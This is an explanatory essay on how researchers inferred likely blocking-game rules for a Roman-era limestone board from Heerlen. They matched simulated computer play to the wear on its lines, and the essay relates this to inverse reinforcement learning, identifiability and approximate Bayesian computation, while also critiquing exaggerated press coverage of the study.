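# What worn game boards show about inferring rules and goals from behaviour

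## Background: inferring rules and goals from what is left behind

Many old board games survive only as a pattern of lines cut into stone, perhaps with some playing pieces, and no text explains how people used them. Others have vanished because players drew the board on the ground and moved sticks and stones across it, according to *AI simulation helps calculate the rules of an unknown Roman board game* (2026), a news item from the archaeology journal Antiquity. Archaeologists usually identify a board by matching its pattern to a game known from a written source or a picture. When nothing matches, the object may still carry use wear, surface damage such as the abrasion a piece leaves when a player slides it along a line. What does that wear show about how people played, and does it show anything about what they were trying to do?

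Wear is one kind of trace, a lasting physical mark of past activity. A deep groove suggests that many pieces moved along a line, but many different games might involve that movement. In 2026 a team led by the archaeologist Walter Crist tried to address this problem for a Roman-era stone from Heerlen in the Netherlands. They had computer programs play candidate games on the stone's lines and compared the play with the wear.

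Computer scientists work on a problem of the same form in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), where they observe what a person, animal or machine does and try to infer its goals. In both cases, the investigator reasons back from a product of someone's choices to what lay behind them.

### What a ruleset contains

A ruleset is a full set of game rules. It fixes the starting position, the legal moves and how the game ends, which normally includes who wins. The legal moves determine what a player may do, but which of them a player has reason to make also depends on the aim. In ordinary draughts, for example, a player tries to capture the opponent's pieces, while in giveaway draughts a player wins by losing every piece. The board, the pieces and the permitted moves are the same in both, yet a good move in one is often a blunder in the other. Someone could not tell from a list of the legal moves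 which game two people were playing, but could probably tell by watching them for an evening.

The same is true of blocking games, the type that matters for the Heerlen stone, in which a player wins by leaving the opponent no legal move. The pieces in a blocking game can move in the same way as those in a game with a different ending.

The winning condition is only the official aim. A parent may play to keep a child interested, and a gambler may lose the first game on purpose. No ruleset includes such private goals, but they affect play and so may affect the wear on the board.

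### Behaviour, policies and rewards

IRL uses a few basic terms, which a board game can illustrate. A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment, which in a board game means where every piece stands and whose turn it is. An action is something the agent can do in that state, here a legal move. A policy describes what the agent does in every state, either as a single action or as a set of probabilities over actions. It covers even positions that never come up, so a long record of games still contains only part of a policy. A reward function describes what the agent wants by assigning a number to each step or outcome. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the obvious reward function for chess, which is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

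Rewards arrive over time, so to do well an agent has to look past the next one. A chess player may give up a pawn to win thirty moves later. The value of an action is the total reward the agent can expect from it and everything that follows. Many formulations multiply later rewards by a discount factor between 0 and 1, so they count for less. In a two-player game, the total also depends on the opponent, whose replies help determine the next state.

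In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function, and the program improves its policy by trial and error. Chess programs have reached superhuman strength this way, by playing against themselves. In inverse reinforcement learning, the investigator starts with the policy, or a sample of behaviour from it, and tries to infer the reward function.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the problem of inferring goals from behaviour to the control theorist Rudolf Kalman. In 1964 he asked whether someone who observes the optimal way of controlling a system can recover the cost function that makes it optimal. Economists took up similar questions in the 1970s, when they tried to determine people's utility functions from observation. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*,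 posed the problem for machine learning as finding an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Part of the motive was that nobody can inspect the reward function of a human or an animal directly. People may know that speed and cost both matter to them without being able to say how much weight they give each.

Two years later, Ng and Russell (2000) treated the problem mathematically in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They assumed that the behaviour is optimal, meaning that no other policy would earn the agent more reward, and asked which reward functions would make it optimal. Two of their three algorithms start from the entire policy. The third starts from a finite set of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions that an observer could record, and they call this the more realistic case. In all three cases, a large set of reward functions fits the same policy,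 a problem they named degeneracy.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) describes the basic version of the problem, in which the observer knows the agent's environment and optimal policy and must infer only its reward function. Amin and Singh give the example of a psychologist who wants to understand what motivates a mouse. An archaeologist with a worn board knows less. The environment of a board game consists largely of its legal moves, which the archaeologist is also trying to discover, and there is no record of the play except the marks it left.

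### Why machines might learn goals by watching

AI researchers have a practical reason to infer goals from behaviour, because reward functions are hard to write. A reward function for chess is easy, but Rawat and Rust repeat an example from earlier work of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg, where it is unclear what numbers would express doing the job well. A plausible guess can go badly wrong. In a standard textbook example, a designer rewards a vacuum robot for cleaning up dirt, and the best policy under that reward is to repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again. If a robot could infer what people want from what they do, the designer might not have to guess. This hope is also why IRL comes up in discussions of how to give more powerful AI systems goals that match human ones.

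The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of estimates how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery when choosing routes. Barnes and colleagues based the estimate on 110 million trips from Google Maps, and recommendations that used it improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

A machine could also just copy what people do, which researchers call imitation learning. This doesn't require assuming that the behaviour is optimal, but it works less well when circumstances change. A copied policy for a road network gives no guidance on the day a bridge closes, whereas a traveller's feelings about distance and hills still apply. Cao and colleagues argue for this reason that it matters to find the agent's own reward function rather than any that reproduces its behaviour, because only the right one supports predictions about what the agent would do in a different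 setting. Economists want to know preferences for the same purpose. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, with little variation over time, so past behaviour alone is little help in predicting what a lower tax would do. Rawat and Rust describe how economists estimated what Danish car buyers want and then computed how those buyers would act under taxes that the country has never had.

An archaeologist gains something similar from working out a game's rules. If the rules are correct, they also cover positions that left no mark on the board, which a map of the wear does not, and people could use them to play the game again.

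### Too little evidence, or the wrong kind

Underdetermination occurs when the evidence fits several incompatible hypotheses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of a shopper who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The total rules out six oranges. If the shopper bought some of each, it leaves four possibilities, from one orange and eight apples to four oranges and two apples. Identifying the actual purchase requires different evidence, such as an itemised receipt, because rechecking the total cannot narrow the possibilities further.

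Economists distinguish uncertainty that shrinks as observations accumulate from uncertainty that persists however large the sample grows. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, credits the distinction to Tjalling Koopmans, who formalised it in 1949. To isolate the second kind, Koopmans supposed that the investigator already knows the exact probability distribution behind the observations, which no finite sample can supply, and asked what would still be in doubt. Anything an investigator could in principle recover from unlimited data of a given kind is called identifiable from data of that kind.

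Missing answers in a survey show how a question can fail this test. A larger survey brings in more answers, but also more people who do not answer. Unless the researchers know something about why people do not answer, they cannot determine the average for the whole population, even with an unlimited sample. They can often still give a range. Manski calls this partial identification, meaning that data and assumptions narrow the possibilities without reducing them to one, as the shopper's total did. As Manski (2022) writes in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, more data of the same kind cannot solve an identification problem. The investigator needs stronger assumptions or different data.

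For a worn board, the two difficulties need different remedies. One stone with faint wear is a small sample, and twenty more like it would help. But if two rulesets would lead the same players to wear the lines in the same proportions, no number of boards could distinguish the rulesets by those proportions. A written account of the game or a picture of people playing it might distinguish them.

Philosophers make a related distinction between questions that present evidence leaves open and questions that all possible evidence would leave open. Tulodziecki, in *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues*, describes the rivalry between the particle and wave theories of light. Both could explain refraction, and it took about a century for an experiment to decide between them. Similarly, wear may never be enough to identify a ruleset, but the question could still be settled if someone finds a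 text.

Tulodziecki also warns against counting every compatible story as a serious rival, since with enough ingenuity people can make a faked moon landing fit the evidence too. Similarly, anyone could write a rule that sends pieces down each line in exact proportion to its wear, but that rule would have no historical value despite fitting perfectly.

Econometricians describe inference as combining assumptions with data to reach conclusions. Manski's "law of decreasing credibility" holds that stronger assumptions make an inference less credible. When we infer rules from a game board, the data are the wear, and the assumptions include which rulesets are worth considering and how people choose their moves.

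### The noisily rational agent

Ng and Russell's assumption of optimal behaviour is an account of that sort, and a brittle one. An optimal agent never makes a worse move when a better one is available, so a single slip would be enough to rule out the true reward function. Much later work assumes instead a noisily rational agent, or Boltzmann agent, which chooses better options more often but not always. The probability of an option is proportional to exp(β × its value), where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Written out in full:

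P(option *i*) = exp(β × *v*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β × *v*ⱼ)

Here *v*ᵢ is the value of option *i*, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the agent's options, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The parameter β describes how reliably the agent picks higher-valued options. At β = 0 it picks every option equally often. As β grows, it picks the best option more often, and in the limit it always picks it. Dividing the probability of option 1 by that of option 2 gives exp(β × (*v*₁ − *v*₂)), so the relative frequency of two options depends only on β and the difference between their values.

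Machine-learning researchers know this formula as softmax, and economists know it as the multinomial logit. Rawat and Rust write it with a scale σ, which is 1/β. They note that the two fields explain the randomness differently. In the economists' models, a person always takes the best option, and the choice looks random only because the person is responding to something the observer cannot see. Some IRL methods treat the randomness as error, and others give the agent a preference for varied behaviour. An observer cannot tell from the formula which explanation is right. On a game board, a few scratches along an unpopular line might come from mistakes, or from positions in which that line was the best one to take.

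### The two-route board

The two-route board is an invented example, much simpler than any real game, with no opponent. A piece can travel from start to goal along either one centre line or two edge lines, one after the other. Arriving is worth 10, and each line travelled subtracts 1. The centre line subtracts a further *c*, which stands for anything besides length that might put a player off it. The player can also leave the piece where it is, which is worth 0.

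| Option | Lines travelled | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Centre route | 1 | 10 − 1 − *c* = 9 − *c* |
| Edge route | 2 | 10 − 2 = 8 |
| Staying put | 0 | 0 |

Someone who finds the board later does not know *c* or β, or even whether the rules allowed a piece on the centre line. The finder can see only the wear on three lines, and every trip round the edge wears two of them.

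## How rules were inferred from the Heerlen stone

In 2020 Walter Crist, who studies ancient games at Leiden University, saw a stone in a museum in Heerlen that the curators called a game. He did not recognise the pattern, but from the right angle he noticed wear along the lines, as Larson (2026) reports in *How researchers learned the rules of an ancient Roman board game*. Crist faced the same problem as someone who finds the two-route board, but he had many more lines to explain and had to allow for an opponent.

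In *Ludus Coriovalli*, published in February 2026, Crist, Piette and five colleagues conclude that the stone was most likely a game board and that people probably played a blocking game on it.

### The stone and its wear

The stone, object 04433 in Het Romeins Museum, is a block of white Jurassic limestone measuring 212 × 145 × 71 mm and weighing 3.38 kg. Someone shaped it into a rough oval, smoothed the top, and cut a rectangle into the top with four diagonal lines and one straight line inside. The limestone comes from Norroy in north-eastern France. Builders in the northern provinces valued it as a soft, white substitute for marble and normally used it for large architectural pieces, so a block this small is unusual.

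The museum's archives give only Heerlen as the stone's findspot, and Leiden University's *Researchers crack the rules of unknown board game from the Roman period* (2026) puts the discovery in the late 19th or early 20th century. Heerlen stands on the remains of Coriovallum, a Roman town inhabited from the reign of Augustus until AD 476. Crist and colleagues infer the stone's date from the townspeople's frequent reuse of architectural stone between about AD 250 and 476. They think someone probably cut down an ornamental block during that period. Photographs often show the stone with Roman glass pieces on it, but these were not found with it, according to Smithsonian magazine's *This Ancient Roman Game Board Was a Mystery*. A set found with the stone might have shown how many pieces each side had.

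Roman players typically used flat or domed counters of glass or stone, which are easier to push than to pick up. Hard counters sliding over soft limestone would abrade it. The largest counters from Coriovallum are 20 mm across, so the team expected wear from play to lie within 20 mm of a line. A smooth zone along one diagonal is visible to the naked eye. Its inner edge runs parallel to the line, 16 to 18 mm from it, and its outer edge is not apparent. A 20 mm counter centred on the line would reach only 10 mm to either side, so if counters of that size made this zone, the players did not keep them centred.

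Luk van Goor, of the restoration studio Restaura, made a depth map of the stone by combining two techniques. Photogrammetry builds a three-dimensional model from overlapping photographs, and photometric stereo recovers fine relief from how a surface looks under light from different directions. The map showed that the surface is generally lower around the lines, in places by a fraction of a millimetre, and revealed smoothed zones that nobody had seen by eye.

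Under the microscope, the grains in the smoothed zones are level, most clearly along the worn diagonal. Elsewhere on the top they are rounded and uneven, like those on the underside and on a Roman inscription in the same limestone. The team also examined a freshly broken piece of Norroy limestone, whose grains differ from both. These comparisons make it less likely that the grains were levelled when the stone was worked. They suggest that something harder than limestone rubbed the surface along the lines, but don't show what it was.

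### Other explanations of the stone

Rieche interpreted the stone as a game board in 1984, but no other known object carries the same pattern, so Crist and colleagues considered what else it might be. Architects sometimes drew plans on stone, as on a pavement at Baalbek, but at a much larger scale. The Heerlen stone also has a bevelled edge, so its lines could not have continued onto a neighbouring slab. Stonemasons cut guide marks that they did not mean anyone to see, but someone took the trouble to smooth the surface that carries these lines. The block is too thick to be a marked-up tile for *opus sectile*, a mosaic of shaped pieces, because craftsmen usually cut such tiles from thin plaques. It is also unlikely to be a building block, because the town's builders preferred a limestone from less than 5 km away for foundations and walls.

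The wear adds to these arguments from the stone's shape and material. Grinding food or pigment can wear a stone unevenly, but it doesn't require lines, and the wear on this stone follows them. Crist and colleagues say three possibilities remain. A mason might have been rubbing out guidelines. Someone might have used the lines to position objects while abrading them, though nobody has documented such a craft and the team calls the idea purely speculative. Or some process might have worn the stone around the lines by coincidence after people discarded it.

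Some of the lines run so close to the edge of the stone that a piece might fall off, which is a difficulty for the idea that the stone was a game board. The team tested this with Roman pieces and found that they rest on the surface even there. The team also notes that the stone may have sat inside something larger, such as a table.

In Maastricht University's *Thanks to AI, we can play a Roman game again*, the museum's curator, Karen Jeneson, says that the team found no alternative explanation, "So, the stone really is a board game." The paper, which she co-wrote, is less certain and concludes that other interpretations "cannot be entirely ruled out". The paper's wording fits the evidence better, since a mason erasing guidelines would also have left wear along the lines.

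### Six boards and 130 configurations

To simulate play on a computer, researchers must specify exactly where a piece can stop and which points each line connects. The lines on the stone are too imprecise to settle this. The centre line and the diagonals might meet at a single point or at three separate ones close together. Some short lines extend outside the main rectangle and could be part of the board or slips of the tool. Crist and colleagues drew up six readings of the lines, which they call boards 1 to 6.

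The team took candidate rules from the games database of Ludii, a program that can represent and play many different board games. Ludii came out of the Digital Ludeme Project, a study of traditional games led by Cameron Browne, one of the paper's authors. The team searched for European games with no more than 20 playing sites, the points where pieces can stand, and found essentially two types, alignment games and blocking games. In alignment games, each player has three pieces and tries to get them in a row. Blocking games are rare in Europe, so the team also included some that people play on larger boards.

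The standard blocking game in the study is the Scandinavian *haretavl*, or "hare board", in which three pieces hunt one and there are no captures. In the version Winther describes in *Hare games*, the three hounds cannot move backwards. They win if they leave the hare without a move, and the hare wins if it gets past them. In the Italian *gioco dell'orso*, or bear game, the players swap roles between rounds, and whoever lasts longer before being blocked wins. In the Estonian *jänes soppi*, the sides are equal and each tries to block the other.

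Scientific American's *Rules of mysterious ancient Roman board game decoded by AI* wrongly gives tic-tac-toe as an example of a blocking game. A player wins tic-tac-toe by getting three in a row, which makes it an alignment game, the type that the study rejected.

The team combined different starting positions, legal moves and endings, and varied the number of pieces to suit the size and symmetry of the board. They tried three against one, three against two, two against one and four against two, among others. In some versions they swapped which side moved first. This produced 130 configurations, each pairing a ruleset with one reading of the lines, and 112 of them were variations on haretavl.

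### Two programs play each other

Crist told Larson that the team could have asked people to play thousands of rounds while someone tracked every move. The team used two computer players instead. Ludii offers several methods of choosing moves, and the team chose alpha-beta search. A program using this method looks ahead at its own legal moves, the opponent's replies, and so on for as long as time allows. It scores the positions it reaches and works backwards, assuming that each side will choose its best move.

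The number of positions grows very quickly, so alpha-beta search skips those that cannot affect the decision. If the program has already found a move that guarantees a draw, and then finds that the opponent could answer a second move with a win, it can discard the second move without examining the opponent's other replies.

The team preferred alpha-beta to UCT, the main alternative in Ludii, because alpha-beta tends to play better in small, simple games and makes fewer unrealistic blunders. UCT judges a move by playing out many sample continuations, and gives more of them to moves that have gone well so far. Each program had one second per move and played to win, although Crist and colleagues note that people also play for fun and under social pressures. The programs played 1,000 rounds of each configuration, or 130,000 in all, and the team counted how often pieces moved along each line.

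People had documented the source games in the 19th and 20th centuries, the researchers assembled the variants, and alpha-beta search needs only the rules of the game it is playing. Maastricht University quotes Dennis Soemers, a computer scientist on the team, as saying that they "trained" Ludii with the rules of about a hundred medieval or older games. This could suggest that the program learned what ancient games were like and then worked out this one, but the paper describes no such training.

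### Matching the play to the wear

The wear on the stone is lopsided, with one diagonal smoother than the others, but the simulated boards are symmetrical, so adding up the results of many games can hide lopsided play. Suppose that in a typical game the pieces travel ten times along one diagonal and twice along its mirror image, and that the busier diagonal varies from game to game. Over 1,000 games, each diagonal will average about six, and the lopsidedness disappears. Two real players, however, might wear the same diagonal every time, because they always sit in the same places or because a right-handed player favours the right-hand side.

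The team therefore turned or reflected the records of individual games to make their line counts as similar as possible. This did not change the strategy or outcome of any game. They used a greedy algorithm, which makes the best available choice at each step but may miss the best arrangement overall. The programs did not favour one side while they played, and the team adjusted the records only afterwards, although The Past's *Science Notes* describes this as introducing human biases into the simulations.

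Realignment can mislead, because even random play produces some games that lean to one side, and turning them all the same way makes the lean look systematic. It made little difference here, because eight of the nine configurations that remained at the end met the criteria with or without realignment.

The team then kept a configuration only if pieces used one of the diagonals at least twice as often as the average for all the lines. On the two-route board, the centre line would pass this test only if at least four out of five trips took the centre route. With 80 trips through the centre and 20 round the edge, the three lines have counts of 80, 20 and 20, and the mean is 40. The result also depends on which lines belong to the board, because adding lines that players hardly use lowers the mean, so a diagonal with the same count passes more easily.

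Crist and colleagues then compared each remaining configuration with the stone, using six criteria.

| Criterion for the simulated play | Reason |
|---|---|
| One diagonal is among the most-used lines | One diagonal on the stone has a plainly visible smooth zone |
| That diagonal is in the same position as the worn one | As above |
| Only the bottom and side lines next to it may have more use | The wear on these three lines is impossible to separate |
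| The centre line has no more use than the mean | It shows very little wear |
| No more than a third of the lines go unused | Play should cover most of the board |
| Heavy use is allowed near the corner across from the diagonal | The microscope showed some wear there |

The last criterion is a permission, so it excludes nothing. Two of the others set an exact limit, but "one of the most-used lines" does not. The team made these comparisons case by case, and on at least some readings of the board they eliminated configurations by hand. Another group using the same counts might have kept eight configurations, or eleven. Anyone can check the comparisons, because Crist, Piette and colleagues (2024) released the simulation data, the software and a 3D model as *Ludus Coriovalli AI-Simulated Play*.

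The criteria are also fairly coarse. They check whether the right lines are used more or less than others, but do not compare the depth of wear on each line with the number of moves along it. Two games could both pass even if one had three times as many moves along the diagonal as the other. Crist told Larson that in the surviving games the pieces move along the lines "just proportionately as they were found on the stone", which would be a much stronger match than the published criteria require.

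### The nine survivors

Nine of the 130 configurations met the criteria, all of them blocking games. None of the alignment games did. Seven of the nine have four pieces against two, with every piece on the board at the start. The other two have three against two, and in one of these the players begin with an empty board and take turns placing their pieces.

Every reading of the lines has at least one surviving rule set, so the simulations did not settle which reading is correct. Board 6 has three, all with four pieces against two, and the team did not have to eliminate any of its results by hand. Of the other five boards, one has two and four have one each.

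The team gives other reasons for favouring board 6, which leaves out the lines beyond the rectangle. Makers of other ancient boards also cut lines by mistake. Board 6 also has one playing site, instead of three, where the centre line and diagonals cross. A counter large enough to cause the observed wear would have covered all three sites at once, and the players would have argued about which one it occupied. This argument is sensible, but it is based on the size of the counters rather than the simulated play. Crist and colleagues still do not exclude the other five boards.

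The game that most often matched the wear starts with four pieces along one vertical side of the rectangle and two on the opposite side, and the player with four tries to block the player with two. Its versions differ in who moves first, where the second player's pieces start and which sides the players take. Crist and colleagues suggest that people may have changed such details between games for variety, and all of these versions would still have produced the wear. If so, the game may never have had a single correct version.

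None of the nine survivors has three pieces against one, the standard form of haretavl. The best candidates for the stone are therefore adaptations that the researchers made by changing the number of pieces. Scientific American describes the rule sets as "taken from other known European games", which is true of the starting material but leaves out the researchers' changes.

The main limit on the result, as the paper also states, is that games or variations outside the 130 could have produced the same wear. Soemers also told Maastricht University that Ludii will always find rules for a line pattern like this one. The agreement among the nine is still informative. If the programs play like people, blocking games of this sort can wear the stone in roughly the right places, and the alignment games the team tried do not.

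### How old are blocking games?

No Roman text describes a blocking game, so the claim that people played one in Coriovallum has to fit with what historians know from later periods.

The written evidence for blocking games is recent. In *Haretavl*, Michaelsen (2009) finds the oldest certain Danish mention in a dictionary volume printed in 1802, which describes a game where one player uses several pieces to trap the other's single piece. A word in an unpublished dictionary from around 1700 may refer to the same game. By about 1860 people in many parts of Denmark knew it. On the island of Bornholm they usually chalked the board onto a plank or a table and used nutshells as pieces, three for one player and one for the other. Such a game would leave nothing for archaeologists to find, and Crist and colleagues argue that blocking games could have existed this way for centuries. This explains why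 evidence might be missing, but it doesn't show that Romans played these games.

Boards take the history further back. Crist and colleagues cite haretavl boards from 14th-century Latvia and from Dublin in the 10th or 11th century. In both places, the same object also has a board for Nine Men's Morris, an alignment game. Michaelsen is sure that people were playing haretavl in Riga in the 1200s, and Winther dates the Latvian boards to about 1300. Smithsonian magazine writes that the Heerlen study may push the origin of blocking games back "a full millennium", but the Dublin board is about 400 to 850 years later than the Heerlen stone.

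Some patterns that Romans scratched into stone at Rome, and at Didyma and Aphrodisias in Turkey, may also be boards for blocking games, because later blocking games from France, Italy and Greece use the same patterns. Michaelsen thought in 2009, before the Heerlen study, that people in the ancient Mediterranean probably already knew such games. But a pattern is weak evidence of the rules, because people can play more than one game on it. Winther, in *Bear games*, tried the wheel pattern that is common at Roman sites as a blocking game and found it "almost trivial", so Romans might have used the wheel for something else.

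People may not have minded playing an unbalanced game. Ludii Portal's *Evidence for Hyvn ætter Hare* gives the rules of a Danish game from 1860, in which three hounds chase a hare on a square with a circle drawn round it. Michaelsen reports that the hounds cannot catch the hare on this board. Either the record leaves out a rule or people played a game that one side could never win. Winther suggests that some of these games may have been rituals or children's games, where balance mattered less. Crist and colleagues mention that their favoured four-against-two game is playable, but given the Danish example, this is only modest support for the idea that Romans played it.

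### Headlines and outside reactions

Many public accounts claimed more than the study did. Scientific American's headline says that AI "decoded" the rules, Leiden University's says that researchers cracked them, and Maastricht University writes that "we know the rules". Flinders University's *AI sheds light on an ancient gaming mystery* (2026) first says that AI decoded the rules, but a sentence later it says that the team determined "likely game rules", which is closer to the study's claim. In September 2026, when the magazine *Quest* nominated Crist for a public prize, Leiden University's *Onderzoek naar Romeins bordspel genomineerd voor 'Onderzoek van het jaar'* (2026) again credited the team with reconstructing the rules. It also called the game two thousand years old, although the university had earlier estimated that the stone was 1,500 to 1,700 years old.

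Science News' *AI helps archaeologists solve a Roman gaming mystery* describes one specific game, in which players take turns placing pieces, four against two, and whoever avoids being blocked the longest wins. But in all seven of the surviving four-against-two rule sets, the pieces are already on the board when play begins. The rule about lasting longest comes from gioco dell'orso, and Crist and colleagues do not report it as a finding about the stone.

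People can now play the game, which may add to the impression that the rules are known. Maastricht University's *Play like a Roman* (2026) gives one page of instructions. A hunter with four pieces moves first and tries to trap two prey. The players then swap roles, and whoever needed fewer moves as the hunter wins. These rules are a reasonable choice from among the surviving rule sets, with a scoring system so that someone can win. The sheet also invites players to make the rules more complex.

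Véronique Dasen of the University of Fribourg, an archaeologist outside the team who led a project on Greek and Roman play, called the study "groundbreaking" in Science News and said researchers could use the technique on other lost games. She also thinks archaeologists should look again at Roman graffiti that might be boards for a similar game. If any of those boards show wear, they would be a useful check on the method, because several of them, unlike the Heerlen stone, match the patterns of documented blocking games.

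Jacqueline Meier, an anthropologist at the University of North Florida, told Science News that researchers could say more about the board's role in social life if they knew more about its context and possible pieces. That information is probably lost for the Heerlen stone. Éric Piette, who co-wrote the paper, hopes to study a clay table from El-Mahasna in Egypt next, according to KWABC's *How a Belgian researcher reconstructed a nearly 1,800-year-old Roman board game*. The table dates from between 3900 and 3700 BC and may have been used for offerings.

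## What a trace records and what it loses

The Heerlen team matched the wear on the stone to counts of simulated moves along each line. Counts suit this comparison because abrasion adds up, so after thousands of moves the surface holds a rough tally of how often players used each line. The tally is rough because a heavier hand, a harder counter or some grit removes more stone per move, and because the smoothed zones of neighbouring lines run together.

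### What a tally leaves out

Wear is a tally of moves that doesn't record their order. Five hundred moves along a diagonal leave the same wear whether they came in the openings of many games or the endings of a few. It also doesn't show which player moved, since both players' counters rub the same lines. Scratches can show which way something slid across a surface, but Crist and colleagues found none in the smoothed zones of the stone.

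A pass leaves no mark, and neither does a counter that stays where it is. This is a particular problem for blocking games, because they end when a player cannot move, and so the moment that decides the winner leaves no mark on the stone.

If each edge line on the two-route board has nine times as much wear as the centre line, players made one centre trip for every nine edge trips, because every edge trip wears both edge lines. Each player may have crossed the centre one time in ten, or one player in ten may have always crossed while the rest never did. In the first group, everyone has the same moderate preference for the edge. In the second, one player in ten wants something different from the rest. If a player picked at random makes each trip, any given pattern of wear is exactly as likely with one group as with the other, so more boards would not help to tell them apart. A list of trips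 with the players' names would quickly do so, because in the second group anyone who crosses once will cross again.

Other histories could have left the same wear. A single player might have used the centre on the first ten of a hundred trips and then stopped. People might have played two games on the board, one that forced pieces through the centre and another, played nine times as often, that kept them out of it. The finder also cannot tell how often players stayed put, or whether they made a hundred trips with light counters or fewer trips with heavy ones.

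The philosopher John Sutton observes that traces of many past events often lie on top of one another, which makes any single event hard to recover. This affects the Heerlen result because Crist and colleagues tested each configuration as though it were the only game played on the stone, although they accept that people could have played many rulesets on it. A game that makes heavy use of the centre line fails their criteria on its own. But people could have played it now and then alongside a game that hardly uses that line, and the combined wear could still have met the criteria.

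### Inferring goals from a summary

Most IRL methods need a record of states and actions. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Summary Data*, asked what an observer can infer from less. In their example, a commuter may take any reasonable route to work and likes some kinds of scenery more than others. They asked whether someone who knows only how long the commute took can infer anything about those preferences.

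Kangasrääsiö and Kaski describe the loss of information with a summary function, σ, which turns a full path into what the observer sees. For the commuter, σ keeps the duration and drops the route. σ may be random, so the same path can produce different observations. Summaries like this are common. Logging a computer user's clicks is cheaper than logging their eye movements, a poker player hides cards on purpose, and an organisation may publish only totals to protect people's privacy.

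Some earlier IRL methods already worked from a summary, the average number of times an agent encounters each feature of its environment, and line counts are averages of this kind. These methods suit the two-route board, where the penalty for a move depends on the line used. They work less well for a blocking game, because the reward comes from trapping the opponent, which total line use doesn't measure.

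With a general summary, the observer has to consider every path that might lie behind it. Let θ stand for whatever is unknown, such as the commuter's feelings about each type of scenery. The likelihood of θ, meaning the probability of the observed summaries if θ is correct, is

L(θ) = Πᵢ Σ_ξ P(*s*ᵢ | ξ) × P(ξ | θ)

*s*ᵢ is the *i*th observed summary and ξ is a possible path. P(ξ | θ) is the probability that an agent with those preferences takes the path, and P(*s*ᵢ | ξ), which comes from σ, is the probability that the path produces the summary. The formula multiplies these two probabilities for each path, adds the products over all paths (Σ), and then multiplies the sums for all the observations (Π).

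If players on the two-route board each cross the centre one time in ten, any particular order of ten trips with one crossing has a probability of 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 0.039. The crossing could be any of the ten trips, so the probability of exactly one crossing is ten times that, or about 0.39. A hundred trips with ten crossings have about 17 trillion possible orders, but on this board they are all equally probable, so we can multiply instead of adding them one by one. In a real game, each move changes which moves are available next, and every history has its own probability.

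Kangasrääsiö and Kaski found that the time their exact calculation took rose steeply with the size of the problem. They therefore also used approximate Bayesian computation (ABC), which replaces the sum with simulation:

1. Choose a candidate value of θ and work out how an agent with those preferences would behave.
2. Simulate that behaviour.
3. Apply σ to the simulated behaviour, to produce the kind of summary the observer has.
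4. Measure the discrepancy between the simulated and the real summary.
5. Accept the run if the discrepancy is no larger than a tolerance, ε.

The share of a candidate's runs that are accepted substitutes for its likelihood. Suppose the person who found the two-route board knows that players made 100 trips, ten through the centre, and wants to compare three kinds of player.

| Chance of crossing on each trip | Runs with 5 to 15 crossings | Runs with 9 to 11 crossings |
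|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94% | 38% |
| 20% | 13% | 1% |
| 50% | Practically none | Practically none |

If the finder thought all three candidates equally plausible beforehand, the wider tolerance gives the 10% player a probability of about 88%, and the narrower one about 97%. The narrower tolerance distinguishes better between the candidates but discards more simulations.

Kangasrääsiö and Kaski tried their methods in a grid world, a simulated map of square cells. An agent started at a random cell on the edge and walked to a goal in the middle. The map had walls of two or three types of terrain, which might represent swamp or forest, and the agent disliked each type to a different degree. The observer saw only where the agent started and how many steps it took.

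That was enough to recover the agent's dislikes with good accuracy. The approximate methods did about as well as the exact one on small grids, and they also worked on grids too large for it. Knowing the map helped the observer infer these dislikes. If an agent takes four more steps than the direct route, and the only detour of that length goes round a swamp, the observer can infer that the agent probably dislikes swamps. In an example with two types of terrain, the summaries determined the ratio between the two dislikes well but left their overall strength uncertain.

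A model can closely match a summary of people's behaviour and still get the behaviour itself wrong. In a test with real people, Kangasrääsiö and Kaski fitted a model of how people search a computer menu, using only how long each search took and whether the item was in the menu. For menus that contained the item, the fitted model predicted an average of 980 milliseconds, close to the 970 that people took. But the model made 3.1 eye movements per search, whereas people made 2.2.

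All of this requires the observer to know something about σ. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski consider this unavoidable, and suggest that an observer who does not know σ might estimate it from cases where full paths are also available.

### The Heerlen study as approximate Bayesian computation

Crist and colleagues do not describe their procedure as ABC, but it follows nearly the same steps.

| Step | ABC | Heerlen study |
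|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Values of θ, each with a prior probability | 130 configurations, without probabilities |
| Behaviour | Simulated paths | 1,000 rounds of each configuration between two programs |
| Summary | σ applied to the simulated paths | Moves along each line, after realignment of the games |
| Comparison | A discrepancy measure | Six criteria |
| Tolerance | ε | Cut-offs, such as twice the average line use |
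| Result | A probability for each candidate | A list of nine survivors |

The Heerlen version is stricter in one respect, because its criteria could have rejected all 130 configurations. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski set their tolerance at the smallest discrepancy they expected any candidate to achieve, so at least one candidate always fits, even if all of them are poor.

However, the study does not assign probabilities to the nine configurations that passed. A configuration that barely passes counts the same as one that passes easily, and the team pooled its 1,000 rounds instead of estimating how often a batch of games would pass. Probabilities would also require a judgement about how plausible each ruleset was before anyone looked at the wear. For example, a game that people are known to have played might reasonably get more weight than a variant the researchers made up. Without those judgements,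 we have no basis for ranking the nine or treating them as equally likely.

The more serious gap is in σ. The simulations produce a count of moves, and the study has no tested model of how moves become the abrasion seen on the stone. Crist and colleagues write that other researchers had suggested play might wear a board, but nobody had explored this systematically. Their article describes no experiment that measured the wear from sliding counters over limestone.

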